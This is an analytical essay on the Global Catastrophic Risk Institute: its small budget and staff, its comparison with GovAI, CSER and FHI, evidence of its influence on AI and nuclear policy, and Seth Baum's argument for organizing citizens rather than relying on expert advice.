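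GCRI's publications vary too much for a simple count to measure its output well. All six in 2018 were research papers. The nine in 2022 included a book review, articles for the general public and two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. One of the nine in 2021 was a journal article led by Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, on which Baum was one of 15 authors, and it counts the same as a paper that GCRI's staff planned and wrote themselves.

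The figure for 2018 also leaves out much of the real cost. Baum had often accepted pay well below the market rate, and Barrett and de Neufville earned most of their living from other jobs that had little to do with catastrophic risk. If one and a half researchers would normally cost $180,000 a year, the six papers would have cost $30,000 each at normal rates of pay. GCRI liked to quote an outside analysis that called its budget "shockingly low considering their productivity", but its staff subsidized part of that productivity by accepting less pay.

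GCRI said that its low budget greatly restricted its productivity. To cut costs, its staff did tasks that would have been better outsourced, and they had to spend a relatively large part of their time on fundraising. Baum also does unpaid work that publication counts leave out, including the 32 peer reviews for the journal *Futures* listed on his CV.

### Advice by email and telephone

GCRI has run its advising and collaboration programme every year since 2019. It invites anyone interested in global catastrophic risk to send a short email. Staff then talk to as many people as they can, introduce some to others in the field and invite a few to work on GCRI projects. Participants have ranged from undergraduates to senior professionals.

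In the first year, the staff held 40 individual advising sessions, three group sessions and five group calls on particular subjects, and made 27 introductions. GCRI described the cost as very low because its main expense was a $150 telephone subscription, but that figure excludes the staff's time. In 2021 the staff spoke with 81 of the 96 people who wrote to them, from 24 countries. If each conversation took two hours, including preparation and follow-up, the calls would have taken one person about a month.

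The programme also gave GCRI, which could not afford many employees, a cheap way to find people willing to do research. In 2021 GCRI named 12 fellows, an honour for outstanding contributors. Eight of them had taken part in that year's programme and two in earlier ones. Four participants were due to present research at that year's Society for Risk Analysis meeting.

The number of people advised fell as the staff left, from 81 in 2021 to 23 in 2024. GCRI's introductions rose from 22 in 2022 to 54 in 2023, then fell to 16 in 2024. In 2023, two founders with long-established contacts could apparently still connect many people with little help. These figures measure the programme's activity, but not how many participants went on to careers in the field.

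### Few donors and one director

The model's main advantage is that Baum can change subject without consulting a university department or finding new work for a large staff. In April 2025 he published four commentaries in four weeks, on nuclear war scenarios in Ukraine, world peace, AI and democratic participation. A larger institute might have had specialists in each subject, but few would have asked one person to write about all four.

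GCRI had less freedom when it needed to pay several salaries. In 2021 a single Irlam grant of $200,000 equaled half its annual budget, so losing that donor would have forced it to cut staff or spend its reserves. An institute with two main donors also finds it much harder to turn one down on ethical grounds than an institute with twenty does. GCRI published a statement on the need for recipients to assess their funders' ethics after the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX had briefly been a major source of money for the field, although Baum's CV lists no grant from it.

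GCRI also faces a conflict of interest when funders ask it which other organizations deserve support. It acknowledged having this conflict while its own work lacked money, and argued that better funding would let it give such advice more freely. More money would ease the conflict but not remove it, since GCRI would still be competing with some of the groups it assessed.

GCRI depends even more on Baum than on its donors. It counted 36 publications for 2018, 2019 and 2021 to 2024, and 33 of them appear in his CV, so he was an author of almost all of them, even when GCRI had five people. He also runs the institute and raises its money. GCRI continued after Barrett left for a government job, but it would probably close if Baum left without first finding a successor.

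Baum has said that GCRI failed to grow partly because large donors tend to prefer organizations that are already large, few funders support work on global catastrophes, and those that do usually choose a single risk. He also wrote in 2018 that he had "not always been the most capable fundraiser". In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report*, he repeated that most people wanted work on specific risks, but took full responsibility for the institute's size and said he should have made many of his recent improvements "a long time ago".

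The preference for single risks explains why GCRI struggled to pay for integrated assessment. It explains the contraction after 2022 less well, because GCRI had found money for work on AI, which is a single risk. In its report for 2023, GCRI said that research in the field had grown enough for it to concentrate on public outreach instead. This was reasonable if the aim was to fill gaps left by others, but it was financially risky, since GCRI's largest donor had paid for AI projects and GCRI was still working out how to fund the outreach. Baum considered closing GCRI in 2024 but decided that the world still needed an independent institute that worked across the risks.

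The small team also limits who takes part in GCRI's decisions. In January 2023, after Fitzgerald and Owe had left, GCRI publicly expressed regret about its team's lack of demographic diversity and promised to promote diversity in the field. That year it worked with groups in Africa and the Spanish-speaking world and contacted people in India, Japan, southeast Asia and the Muslim world. These efforts could make the field more diverse without changing GCRI's own team. Advisees and partners can propose projects, but only Baum and Barrett were left to decide which ones GCRI would pursue, and by the end of 2024 Baum was the only core team member left to make that decision.

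## Comparison with larger and university-based centres

GCRI is both poor and independent of any university, and it is easy to mistake the effects of one for the effects of the other. An independent institute can be much richer than a university centre. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent group in Berkeley that does mathematical research on AI safety, spent about $7.5 million, while the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), part of Cambridge University, spent $1.3 million. GCRI spent about $400,000.

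GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and left the university in 2021, partly to run its own operations more freely. After leaving, it was at first affiliated with a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organization.

| | Host | Spending | Staff | Main sources of money |
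|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRI | None | About $400,000 (2021) | 5 (2021); 1 in the core team (end of 2024) | Gordon Irlam's foundation and donors giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2017–2024) |
| GovAI | None since leaving Oxford | $11.9 million (2025) | 40 full-time, including visiting posts (end of 2025) | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy (2025) |
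| CSER | Cambridge University | $1.3 million (2021) | Not given | Fixed-term grants, due to end between 2022 and mid-2024 |
| FHI | Oxford University, until it closed in 2024 | Not disclosed (2021) | Not given; hiring freeze (2021) | Open Philanthropy, up to about £13.4 million over three years (2018); others included Elon Musk and the European Research Council |

In late 2021 GovAI had about $3.5 million, which it expected to last two or three years. Its spending in 2025 was therefore roughly seven to ten times what it had planned when it left Oxford. GCRI shrank over the same period, although both institutes were independent and received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The difference probably has more to do with their subjects. GovAI works on one risk, which is what Baum says most funders want, and interest in that risk grew greatly after 2022.

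### What a university supplies and what it costs

The clearest benefit of being based at a university is the use of its name. According to GiveWell's notes of its 2013 conversation with Baum, CSER's founders were using "the Cambridge brand" and their own influence to bring important people together and attract attention. CSER has since held more than thirty workshops for academics, officials and companies, and helped set up a group on future generations in the British Parliament. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Cambridge and how much to the founders. One of them, the astronomer Martin Rees, is a former president of the Royal Society, and many people would have accepted his invitation wherever he worked.

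A university also supplies colleagues and students. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, spent about as much as CSER in 2021. The academics connected with it produced far more papers than an institute with a handful of employees could write. Some of these academics worked at other universities, including Princeton and Cornell.

GCRI gets some of these benefits from universities without belonging to one. In 2015 Baum was its only full-time employee, and he said that many of its volunteers were academics who contributed as part of their normal jobs. Their universities were in effect paying for some of GCRI's research. He also said that GCRI published mainly in academic journals, despite the extra effort and delay, because peer review nearly always improved the work and publication significantly improved its reputation. Publishing in respected journals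 can partly make up for not having a university affiliation.

GovAI has bought other substitutes. In 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to central London, where it holds its own events. It evidently still attracts young researchers, although one outside reviewer worried when it left Oxford that it would lose prestige. It received about 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025 and took 81 fellows. GCRI cannot offer the people in its advising programme a salary and office space.

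The main disadvantage of a university host is that the research centre has less control. A centre that has found a donor and a good candidate may still need the university's permission to take the money or make the appointment. Donors have considered this enough of a problem to support the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that hires engineers and assistants for university groups when the universities make hiring difficult. It spent $2.3 million in 2021, more than CSER's whole budget, and CSER and FHI were among the groups it helped.

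Oxford had barred FHI from raising money by 2021 and closed it in April 2024 after 19 years. FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, but that is only its side of the dispute. CSER still operates at Cambridge, so university hosting does not always end in closure.

University centres have another disadvantage for donors who want work on a particular problem, because academics expect to choose their own subjects. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed several organizations in the field, suggested that many CSER researchers were not really focused on the long-term future. GCRI's donors could be more confident that they were paying for work on catastrophes, but Baum could not count on a university to keep him employed if they stopped giving. CSER's researchers had only limited protection of this kind, since every grant CSER held in 2021 was due to run out within three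 years.

### The far future and the people in charge

In 2015, Baum described an informal division of labour in which FHI developed fundamental theory and GCRI made the ideas more practical. He acknowledged that this was a simplification. FHI researchers also gave practical advice, writing with colleagues from CSER and GovAI to recommend, for example, that the British government appoint a chief risk officer. But the two institutes started from different questions. FHI's philosophers asked what humanity could lose if it never reached its potential, while GCRI's risk analysts asked how a disaster would happen and who could prevent it.

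Baum explained why he starts from decision-makers' concerns in his 2015 article in *Futures*. The article discusses what he called the far future argument, that people should prevent catastrophes to protect civilization over thousands or millions of years. He pointed out that many people are not motivated by this argument, but his main claim was that most measures against catastrophe don't need it. Some catastrophes could happen soon, so preventing them protects people alive now. Other measures bring benefits that officials already want.

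One of Baum's examples that year was a change to New York's zoning rules, which the city promoted as a way to provide affordable housing but which he expected to reduce greenhouse gas emissions too. A government can similarly justify grain stores as preparation for droughts and hurricanes. Baum advised talking to decision-makers, which can also show that an idea will not work. He had tried to interest people in the insurance industry in covering global catastrophes, and became fairly sure that it could not be done.

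The case for starting with the far future is that benefits to people alive today do not always justify enough protection. Suppose a network of refuges would cost $1 billion and reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. With eight billion people alive, the network would save 80 lives on average, at $12.5 million each, and a government might reasonably spend the money on hospitals instead. If extinction would also prevent the lives of 800 billion future people, the cost falls to about $124,000 per life and the refuges look like very good value. If the government refused to fund them, an adviser who had mentioned only the benefits to people alive today would have no good answer.

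Benefits of other kinds can also disappear. A city that builds denser housing because homes are expensive may stop when prices fall, whatever is happening to the climate, while an official who cares about the long-term danger still has a reason to continue.

Baum acknowledged in the 2015 article that some measures make sense only for the sake of the far future, and that the subject inspires some people to do more. It has also inspired donors. Baum told GiveWell in 2013 that research on global catastrophic risk had influenced the effective altruist community, which later supplied much of the field's money. He also said that FHI and Bostrom had gained influence by putting their work online, answering journalists and taking part in policy. Jaan Tallinn, one of GCRI's main donors, also co-founded CSER, so GCRI's practical work has relied on some of the same support as the more philosophical centres.

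Baum's approach therefore seems better for persuading an official to take a particular step, while the philosophical approach gives a fuller answer to how much protection is worth paying for. The two conflict only if officials stop listening because they hear too much about the far future, or adopt only the cheap measures because they hear too little about it.

Risk analysis is also less distinctive of GCRI than it was in 2011. Even in 2015, Baum saw many parallels between CSER's planned research and GCRI's. More recently, GovAI published a study by Luca Righetti of how AI might affect bioterrorism. He considered a scenario in which AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. He estimated that this might raise the annual probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths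 a year. That works out to an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

Righetti's calculation multiplies probability by severity, as GCRI's risk analysts do, and his inputs are similarly uncertain. But he also had six specialists and five exceptionally accurate forecasters review it. Their median estimates were similar to his, though all of them were highly uncertain. A small institute can build such a model but will find it harder to recruit eleven reviewers.

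### What outside reviewers thought of GCRI

The most regular outside assessments came from Larks, a pseudonymous donor with a background in institutional investment. Every year from 2016 to 2021, Larks published a comparison of AI safety organizations on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, based mainly on their papers and spending. In one comparison, Larks called GCRI's productivity "especially noteworthy" because its budget was about a tenth of a larger group's.

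The 2021 comparison was more neutral. It described six GCRI publications, most of them in a sentence or two. The reviewer knew of nothing else like the surveys of AGI projects, but thought the classifications were sometimes fairly subjective. GCRI had also published a statement condemning the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and the reviewer found its link between the attack and global genocide "a bit of a stretch". The reviewer called papers from FHI and CSER excellent, but did not describe any GCRI paper that way.

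The review did not formally recommend giving money to any organisation, including GCRI, because the reviewer had conflicts of interest that could not all be made public. The reviewer's own donation went to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was the likely second choice. GCRI had about $600,000 in cash and pledges and planned to spend $350,000 in 2022, so it had enough for 1.7 years. The reviewer was sceptical of charities that said they needed much more than 18 months' money in reserve, and by that standard GCRI's need was not urgent. But its healthy reserve was a poor guide to how fragile the institute was, as two of its four remaining team members left a year later.

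The reviewer's priorities also put GCRI at a disadvantage. The comparisons covered only AI in any depth, though GCRI worked on many risks, and they counted papers rather than outreach. The reviewer valued technical research most and thought that many strategy papers added little, while GCRI did no technical AI research and published mostly on strategy and ethics. The reviewer was also sceptical of attempts to link present-day AI problems with extreme risks, which GCRI was trying to do, and thought that trying to influence policy through the general public would probably do more harm than good. Someone with different priorities could read the same papers and think much better of GCRI.

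### Why papers per dollar is a poor measure

GCRI looks much more efficient than GovAI if one simply divides spending by publications. GovAI listed 28 publications, reports and working papers for 2025, or one for every $425,000 it spent. GCRI published nine in 2021 and spent about $44,000 for each, about a tenth of GovAI's figure.

But GovAI's spending also paid for 81 fellows, a new office and advice to governments and companies, none of which is included in the count of publications. Comparing publications with the number of researchers gives a very different result. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and it listed about two publications per researcher, while GCRI published 1.8 for each of its five team members. Neither figure is very reliable, because both institutes count papers written mostly by outsiders. GovAI's list includes a paper with 44 authors and two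 editions of an international report to which its staff contributed.

The costs are no easier to compare, because the budget a donor sees may not reflect the full value of the labour and facilities an organisation uses. GCRI's staff accepted low pay and its academic volunteers had salaries from elsewhere, while a university may give a centre offices, libraries and the time of professors it already employs.

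Counting papers also favours some kinds of work over others. MIRI kept most of its research private in 2021, so it would score close to zero even if that research was excellent. A reviewer who can read every paper from a small institute but only a sample from a large university centre will underestimate the centre's output.

Even an accurate average cost per publication would not let a donor predict what additional money would produce. GCRI's budget rose by about $260,000 between 2018 and 2021, and it produced three more publications a year. Each extra publication therefore cost about $87,000, nearly four times the 2018 average. The low average in 2018 was a poor guide to what GCRI would produce with more money, though this does not mean that the increase was wasted.

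A fair comparison would add the value of unpaid work and university support to each institute's costs, and separate spending on research from spending on training and advice. It would divide credit for joint papers among the institutes whose staff wrote them. Specialists in nuclear war, AI and the other subjects would then judge a random sample of papers without knowing which institute produced them. They would also consider whether someone else would soon have done the same work. That test favours GCRI's models of inadvertent nuclear war and surveys of AGI projects, which had few competitors, more than its general papers on AI ethics. The comparison would also need to trace who used the research, since a paper that changes one important decision may be worth more than dozens of unread ones.

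## Evidence of influence

It is hard to show that a decision changed because of a particular paper. An official can cite a study that had no effect on the decision, or have unrelated reasons for adopting a policy that its author recommended. Baum told the Effective Altruism Forum in 2015 that GCRI's ultimate goal was to reduce catastrophic risk. Success at that is even harder to show, because a change in policy would count only if it made a catastrophe less likely.

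### Outputs and outcomes

The political scientist Donald Abelson, in *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, contrasts what think-tank directors say in private with what they tell donors. One director told him that measuring impact on policy was "virtually impossible", but in public several American directors claim enormous influence and cite press mentions, downloads and testimony. Abelson objects that these are outputs, whereas influence concerns the decisions policymakers make. Counting outputs also favours large organizations, which produce more of them and can pay consultants to track them. Julia Clark (2013), in *Measuring Think Tank Performance*, accepts that influence is inherently hard to measure and compares think tanks by their public profile instead.

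Even when a study is clearly linked to a decision, the decision might have been the same without it. Evaluators rarely ask whether it would have been, according to On Think Tanks, a website about the field. Suppose twenty organizations ask an agency to mention catastrophic risk in its rules, and the agency would have agreed if only ten had asked. All twenty can point to matching text in the final rules, but the text would be the same if any one of them had not asked.

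Some influence is also hard to trace. The Hewlett Foundation, which funds think tanks, distinguishes instrumental influence, where research affects a particular decision, from conceptual influence, where it changes how people think about a problem. GCRI's work on neglected risks seems better suited to conceptual influence.

GCRI's influence counts as documented if a record shows that someone used its work. It counts as plausible if the contact and timing fit but other causes could explain the result. An output alone, such as a talk, is not evidence of influence.

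### Citations of the surveys and fault trees

Other researchers have used the surveys of AGI projects. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites the 2017 survey twice, as an inventory of projects and their attitudes to safety, and to support the claim that AGI is a distinct endeavour with its own risks and ethical issues. It also cites Baum's argument that regulation could backfire by making researchers look for ways around it. The review names FHI, MIRI, CSER and the Future of Life Institute as examples of organizations working on AI and AGI but omits GCRI, which suggests that Baum's papers were better known than his institute.

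Social scientists also used the 2020 survey. One sociological analysis of academic writing about AGI ethics took its count of 72 projects from the survey. It also justified studying academics separately by citing the survey's claim that academic and corporate projects differ in their goals and attention to safety. The analysis treated these differences as established, although the survey's evidence for them was weak.

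In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett looked for methods that AI companies could borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They credited Barrett and Baum with the only earlier academic review of several such techniques. That review had suggested fault trees and event trees, which branch forward from an event to its possible outcomes. Koessler and Schuett thought both might be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve interacting economic and political factors as well as component failures.

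Neither technique is among the ten they selected, though one of the ten, bow tie analysis, keeps part of the idea. It maps the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other, with the controls that might stop each. Barrett and Baum's influence here is documented but modest, since they gave later researchers something to improve on. The example is also weak evidence that their work had spread far, because Jonas Schuett had written two journal articles with Baum in 2021 and probably already knew the work.

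GCRI's small size seems to have had little effect on whether researchers cited the surveys, which had few competitors, but it matters more for keeping them current. Fitzgerald, who led the second survey, left GCRI in 2022, and Baum's publication list to May 2025 includes no third survey. The surveys' latest count, 72 projects, predates ChatGPT. No government is known to have used either survey to decide which projects to regulate, which was one of the uses Baum had in mind.

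### Barrett and the American framework for AI risk

In 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, asked for advice on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Baum replied for GCRI, asking NIST to put risks to society "front and center", to consider catastrophic risks explicitly and to have organizations update their risk analyses regularly, for example once a year. He also suggested measuring risk by the usual formula of probability times severity, with harm to society included, so that organizations would not ignore unlikely disasters. He warned that many developers would struggle to estimate these figures for unprecedented events, and proposed that NIST do research to fill some of the gaps.

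NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) recommends that, where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks well enough. This fits GCRI's concerns, but Baum had asked NIST only to consider such risks and had not proposed a rule for stopping. The formula he recommended was, as he noted, already common in engineering and public health, so its use would not show that NIST had followed his advice.

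Others also advised NIST, some more persistently. Researchers at UC Berkeley responded to the original request and then to three successive versions of the framework.

Barrett started a project on AI risk management at GCRI and continued it through Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) addressed catastrophic risks while NIST was still developing its framework. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gave detailed advice to companies that build the largest models.

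The 2025 guidance follows NIST's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to set limits on acceptable risk, to have testers attack a model in search of dangerous abilities, and to check whether it could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Developers should review these steps before deciding whether to proceed with a major stage of development or release. They should also keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure, which is very different from calculating a total with a fault tree, as Barrett had done at GCRI. The guidance most resembles his earlier work in its concern with rare and extreme harm.

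The UC Berkeley group offered NIST an earlier version of its guidance as a resource for a companion document on generative AI. After NIST published that document in July 2024, Barrett and colleagues added material from it to their own guidance. Neither step shows that NIST adopted anything from Berkeley. Barrett and colleagues have also published retrospective tests of the guidance on existing models. These tests can show whether the advice is workable, but not whether companies follow it.

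GCRI's role in starting Barrett's project is documented, but its influence on NIST is only plausible. Comparing each draft of the framework with the comments NIST had just received would test that influence better than comparing GCRI's requests with the final version. If new wording appeared soon after only one or two groups had asked for it, the evidence that they influenced NIST would be much stronger.

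Small size clearly hindered GCRI here. Eight people wrote the 2025 guidance, more than GCRI reported on its core team in any year, and all eight listed Berkeley affiliations. Barrett presented the work at a standards event in *Future Proof?* (2023). His title slide listed his positions at Berkeley and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative but did not mention GCRI, though he was still on its core team. A donor reading these documents would have no reason to credit GCRI.

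### Co-authors who stayed in the field

Several of Baum's co-authors have done notable work in AI governance or catastrophe research, but not all of them should be counted as successes for GCRI. In his CV, Baum marks co-authors who worked as his advisees, assistants or interns. He does not mark Schuett, Peter Cihon or David Denkenberger, who were collaborators, and GCRI may have had little to do with their later careers.

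In 2021 Cihon, Schuett and Baum wrote about how people inside and outside companies could make AI governance serve the public interest. With Moritz Kleinaltenkamp, they also wrote about certifying AI systems. Baum cited the first paper in his advice to NIST. By 2023 Schuett was at GovAI, where he and Koessler continued to work on how companies manage AI. He also led a survey of 51 experts, 98% of whom agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before releasing a model. This continuity makes it plausible that GCRI had some influence, but Cihon's interest in the subject predates his work with Baum, since he published on international AI standards at FHI in 2019.

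Denkenberger, an engineer, studies how to feed people if harvests fail worldwide. He wrote three papers with Baum in 2015 and 2016, two on food and one on refuges, and later co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. But he and Joshua Pearce, another co-author, had already written a book on the food problem, so he probably influenced GCRI's choice of subject more than GCRI influenced his. The joint papers may still have brought his ideas to risk analysts who had not read the book.

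GCRI's influence on Matthijs Maas is more plausible. According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, he attended a 2018 strategy meeting on AGI under GCRI's name. In 2021, he and Charlotte Stix proposed "incompletely theorized agreements" on AI policy, which resemble the shared measures Baum had been seeking since 2016. But they took the idea from legal theory, and Maas had other colleagues who worked on AI governance.

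GCRI's small size probably helped it find collaborators. Baum had few staff, so he needed outside co-authors, and they could work with him without changing jobs or moving. But this also weakens the case that GCRI shaped them, since someone who writes two papers with an institute usually gets their training and salary elsewhere.

### Contracts and meetings with governments

GCRI's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security are its best-documented link to the US government. The titles of the three contracts on emerging technologies began with "Analyzing", "Extending" and "Transitioning". The last title suggests that GCRI was supposed to turn the results into something officials could use. The department's repeated funding shows that someone there valued the work, but there is no evidence that it affected a decision.

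The department later commissioned a national assessment of catastrophic risks from a research centre that RAND operates for it. GCRI had a core team of two in the year of RAND's contract and could hardly have taken on such a project.

In *Global Existential Risks*, Roger Pielke quotes the definition of global catastrophic risk in the 2022 law that ordered the assessment, which covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm" or set back human civilization. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) also uses the words "significantly harm" to describe its subject, so it is plausible that whoever drafted the law had read GCRI's definition, directly or through another source. Confirming this would require a drafting record. Even if it were confirmed, borrowing a definition would be a small form of influence, since Congress could have ordered the same assessment in other words.

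Baum's CV lists no testimony to a legislature, but he has spoken to officials in other settings. In April 2014 he discussed nuclear winter and safer deterrence at a US-hosted experts' meeting for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. None of the five has since moved close to the limit on nuclear weapons that he proposed in 2015. He also spoke at two UN meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in sessions hosted by the campaign group People for Nuclear Disarmament. Those sessions may have attracted mainly people already worried about nuclear war.

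Baum also spoke at the Vienna conference that December, where Austria issued a pledge to work towards prohibiting nuclear weapons. He wrote in support of the pledge the next month, and in 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning the weapons. But the campaign for a ban involved many governments and much larger organizations, including the Red Cross, and would almost certainly have reached the same result without him.

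Baum spoke at a National Academies workshop on rare events in 2021 and a NASA technical meeting on asteroid impacts in 2022. The invitations show that specialists thought he had something useful to say, but not that either body changed its plans. Officials may also absorb an idea without citing its source. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) examines how people working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Union perceive these dangers. Researchers could look for undocumented influence in a similar study by asking officials whose work had changed their minds.

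GCRI's small size matters little for a single talk or consultation response, because one informed person can provide either. Staying in contact with the same officials over several years is harder for a small institute, especially if Baum has to do this while running GCRI and writing most of its papers.

### Articles and talks

Between October 2014 and December 2016, Baum published 13 articles in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In 2018 he wrote an article about preventing an AI catastrophe for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers. Eleven other outlets reprinted it, in countries including Rwanda, Japan, Oman and Cambodia. This is impressive reach for such a small institute, though it is partly due to the distribution service. The number of reprints does not measure how many people read the article or changed their minds because of it.

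A small institute can respond to events quickly. Andrew Rich (2009), in *Policy Influence*, describes how a Senate aide in 1971 received a careful analysis of supersonic transport from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, days after the Senate had voted on it. By contrast, BBC Future published Baum's article on how to evaluate the risk of nuclear war two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He could draw on nearly a decade of research and did not need a large organization's approval. GCRI is slower when it has to do new research, and its nuclear war models appeared three years after the grant for them.

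An unsound idea can also attract attention, as Baum's suggestion about biological weapons in winter-safe deterrence did. There is no sign that the attention moved any government towards smaller nuclear arsenals. Western News reports that Abelson's research similarly found think tanks in general to have less influence than their media presence suggested.

Many of Baum's listeners already took catastrophic risk seriously. His CV lists 32 invited professional presentations from 2012 to 2022, ten of which were seminars or workshops hosted by FHI, CSER or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. These talks may have influenced other researchers, who could then advise governments, but they did not reach decision-makers directly.

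Baum's public presence appears to have weakened after he announced GCRI's shift to public scholarship in January 2023. From then until May 2025, his CV lists one article in an outside publication, about a highway extension in New Jersey, and four commentaries on GCRI's website. It lists no invited professional presentations after October 2022. The CV does not include press interviews, so he may have been more visible than it suggests. GCRI can publish commentaries on its website without an outside editor's approval, but it then has to find readers itself, and it has had to do so without de Neufville, its former director of communications.

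## Baum's case against relying on expert advice

GCRI has spent most of its existence writing for specialists and advising officials, with little documented effect on what governments decide. In the series on democracy that he began in April 2025, Baum concluded that this way of working was itself part of the problem. Baum (2026) writes that his own career has in some respects contributed to the decline of American democracy. His argument has five steps:

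1. Risk experts usually give politically neutral technical analysis directly to government officials.
2. This leaves ordinary citizens out of policymaking.
3. Democracy becomes weaker, and nobody builds the political strength to push back when officials make bad decisions.
4. Organized citizens can elect better politicians, press them for better policies and help put those policies into practice.
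5. Experts should therefore help citizens organize, and use their knowledge to inform what citizens fight for.

The first step describes much of GCRI's own work. The second is weaker, because voters can still write to a senator after an expert has briefed her. Advice excludes citizens if officials treat it as a substitute for public debate, or if it takes up time the expert could have spent with the public. The lost time matters more at GCRI than at most institutes, since Baum does nearly everything himself.

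The third step may also overstate the role of experts. Baum traces much of the decline to around the 1970s, when he thinks American political culture became more individualistic, more accepting of inequality and less interested in civic life. These changes would have weakened democracy whatever risk analysts did. His criticism is more convincing as a claim that experts did little to reverse the decline.

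In 2018 Baum urged researchers to work harder at reaching policymakers. He now wants experts to reach citizens as well, and he still starts from his audience's concerns. His January 2026 article discusses research finding that many Americans already consider the status quo catastrophic, a belief he calls "statusquotastrophe". People who cannot pay their rent may take little interest in warnings about superintelligence, so Baum wants to improve ordinary Americans' lives while reducing catastrophic risk.

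### What the nuclear freeze achieved

Baum's main example is the American campaign of the 1980s for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union. He says it helped end the Cold War and may have prevented a large nuclear war. Its central demand was that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but the Senate did not, and the freeze never became national policy. *Framing Matters* (2012), a sympathetic opinion piece in Common Dreams, still credits the campaign with creating the conditions for President Reagan to drop his refusal to negotiate.

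The timing only partly supports this. The campaign held its largest rally in New York in June 1982, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish their intermediate-range missiles in 1987. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was the Soviet leader and had his own reasons to want fewer weapons. According to The Nation's *Remembering June 12*, the movement clearly weakened public support for Reagan's nuclear build-up, but its success is very hard to separate from his.

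People who have studied the movements against nuclear weapons make modest claims about their effects. The sociologist David Meyer concludes that they worked "sometimes, somewhat, for a while" and made the arms race a little less threatening. In *The Impact of a US Public Constituency on Arms Control*, the physicist Sidney Drell contrasts the failure of SALT II, an arms treaty the United States never ratified, with the success of the public debate over the MX missile.

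The evidence supports Baum's view that citizens influenced nuclear policy, but it doesn't justify a confident claim that they helped end the Cold War. His suggestion that they prevented a nuclear war is even harder to test, because a decade without nuclear war is weak evidence of how likely one was.

### Climate policy, data centres and nuclear power

Baum says that climate advocates in the 2010s fell short with a narrow insider strategy, then succeeded after they involved the grassroots. He probably means the failure of the bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, which the House passed in 2009 but the Senate never voted on. In *Publications*, Baum lists newspaper articles he wrote that July urging the Senate to pass it. The success is presumably the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidized clean energy.

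Public pressure grew between 2009 and 2022. Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015) describes the largest climate march in American history, held in 2014, and a fast-growing campaign to make institutions sell their fossil fuel investments. Democrats had nearly 60 of the 100 Senate seats in 2009 and 50 in 2022, so the number of seats they held cannot explain why the later law passed.

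But the 2022 law offered subsidies instead of capping emissions, and it passed under a budget procedure that required only a simple majority. These differences might explain why it passed even if the grassroots movement contributed nothing. Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025, so whatever political strength the movement had built was not enough to protect them.

Baum's current example is opposition to data centres, which he says is changing policy and hurting AI companies' business models. It should be easier to link a local protest to a refused building permit than to link the nuclear freeze movement to the end of the Cold War. The effect on catastrophic risk is less direct, because a company can build in another county, and residents worried about noise or electricity bills may drop their objections if it offers a quieter building or pays for its own power. Their opposition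 would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe only if it slowed dangerous work or gave governments time to regulate it.

Baum considers opposition to nuclear power harmful because he thinks it comes from misjudging the risks of different energy sources. In 2015 he urged Japan to restart more reactors so it could phase out coal, and wrote that Austria should lead the way on nuclear power. Citizens clearly determined policy in Austria, where voters narrowly rejected opening a finished nuclear plant in a 1978 referendum, and the plant never operated.

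The American case is less clear. Utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, the year of a large demonstration at Seabrook, New Hampshire. But reactors were also becoming more expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. A study of how local people saw the Seabrook protesters, in Petersen's *Citizen Participation in Science Policy*, starts from the observation that protest can influence policy but less is known about how.

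In a June 2026 article, Baum compares the record of policy advocacy with and without significant citizen participation. The comparison is more informative than a list of successful movements, but citizens are more likely to join campaigns that are already popular, and such campaigns might win more often even if participation made no difference.

### Money, procedure and organizing

Three other articles in the series help explain why good advice may not be enough. The May 2026 article on corruption covers how wealthy interests can block good policy and how people can resist them. A senator who agrees that AI companies should have to test their models might still vote against requiring it because she fears losing a donor. Another technical report would not change her vote, but the prospect of losing an election might. AI companies' spending on lobbying and elections makes this problem relevant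 to GCRI's work.

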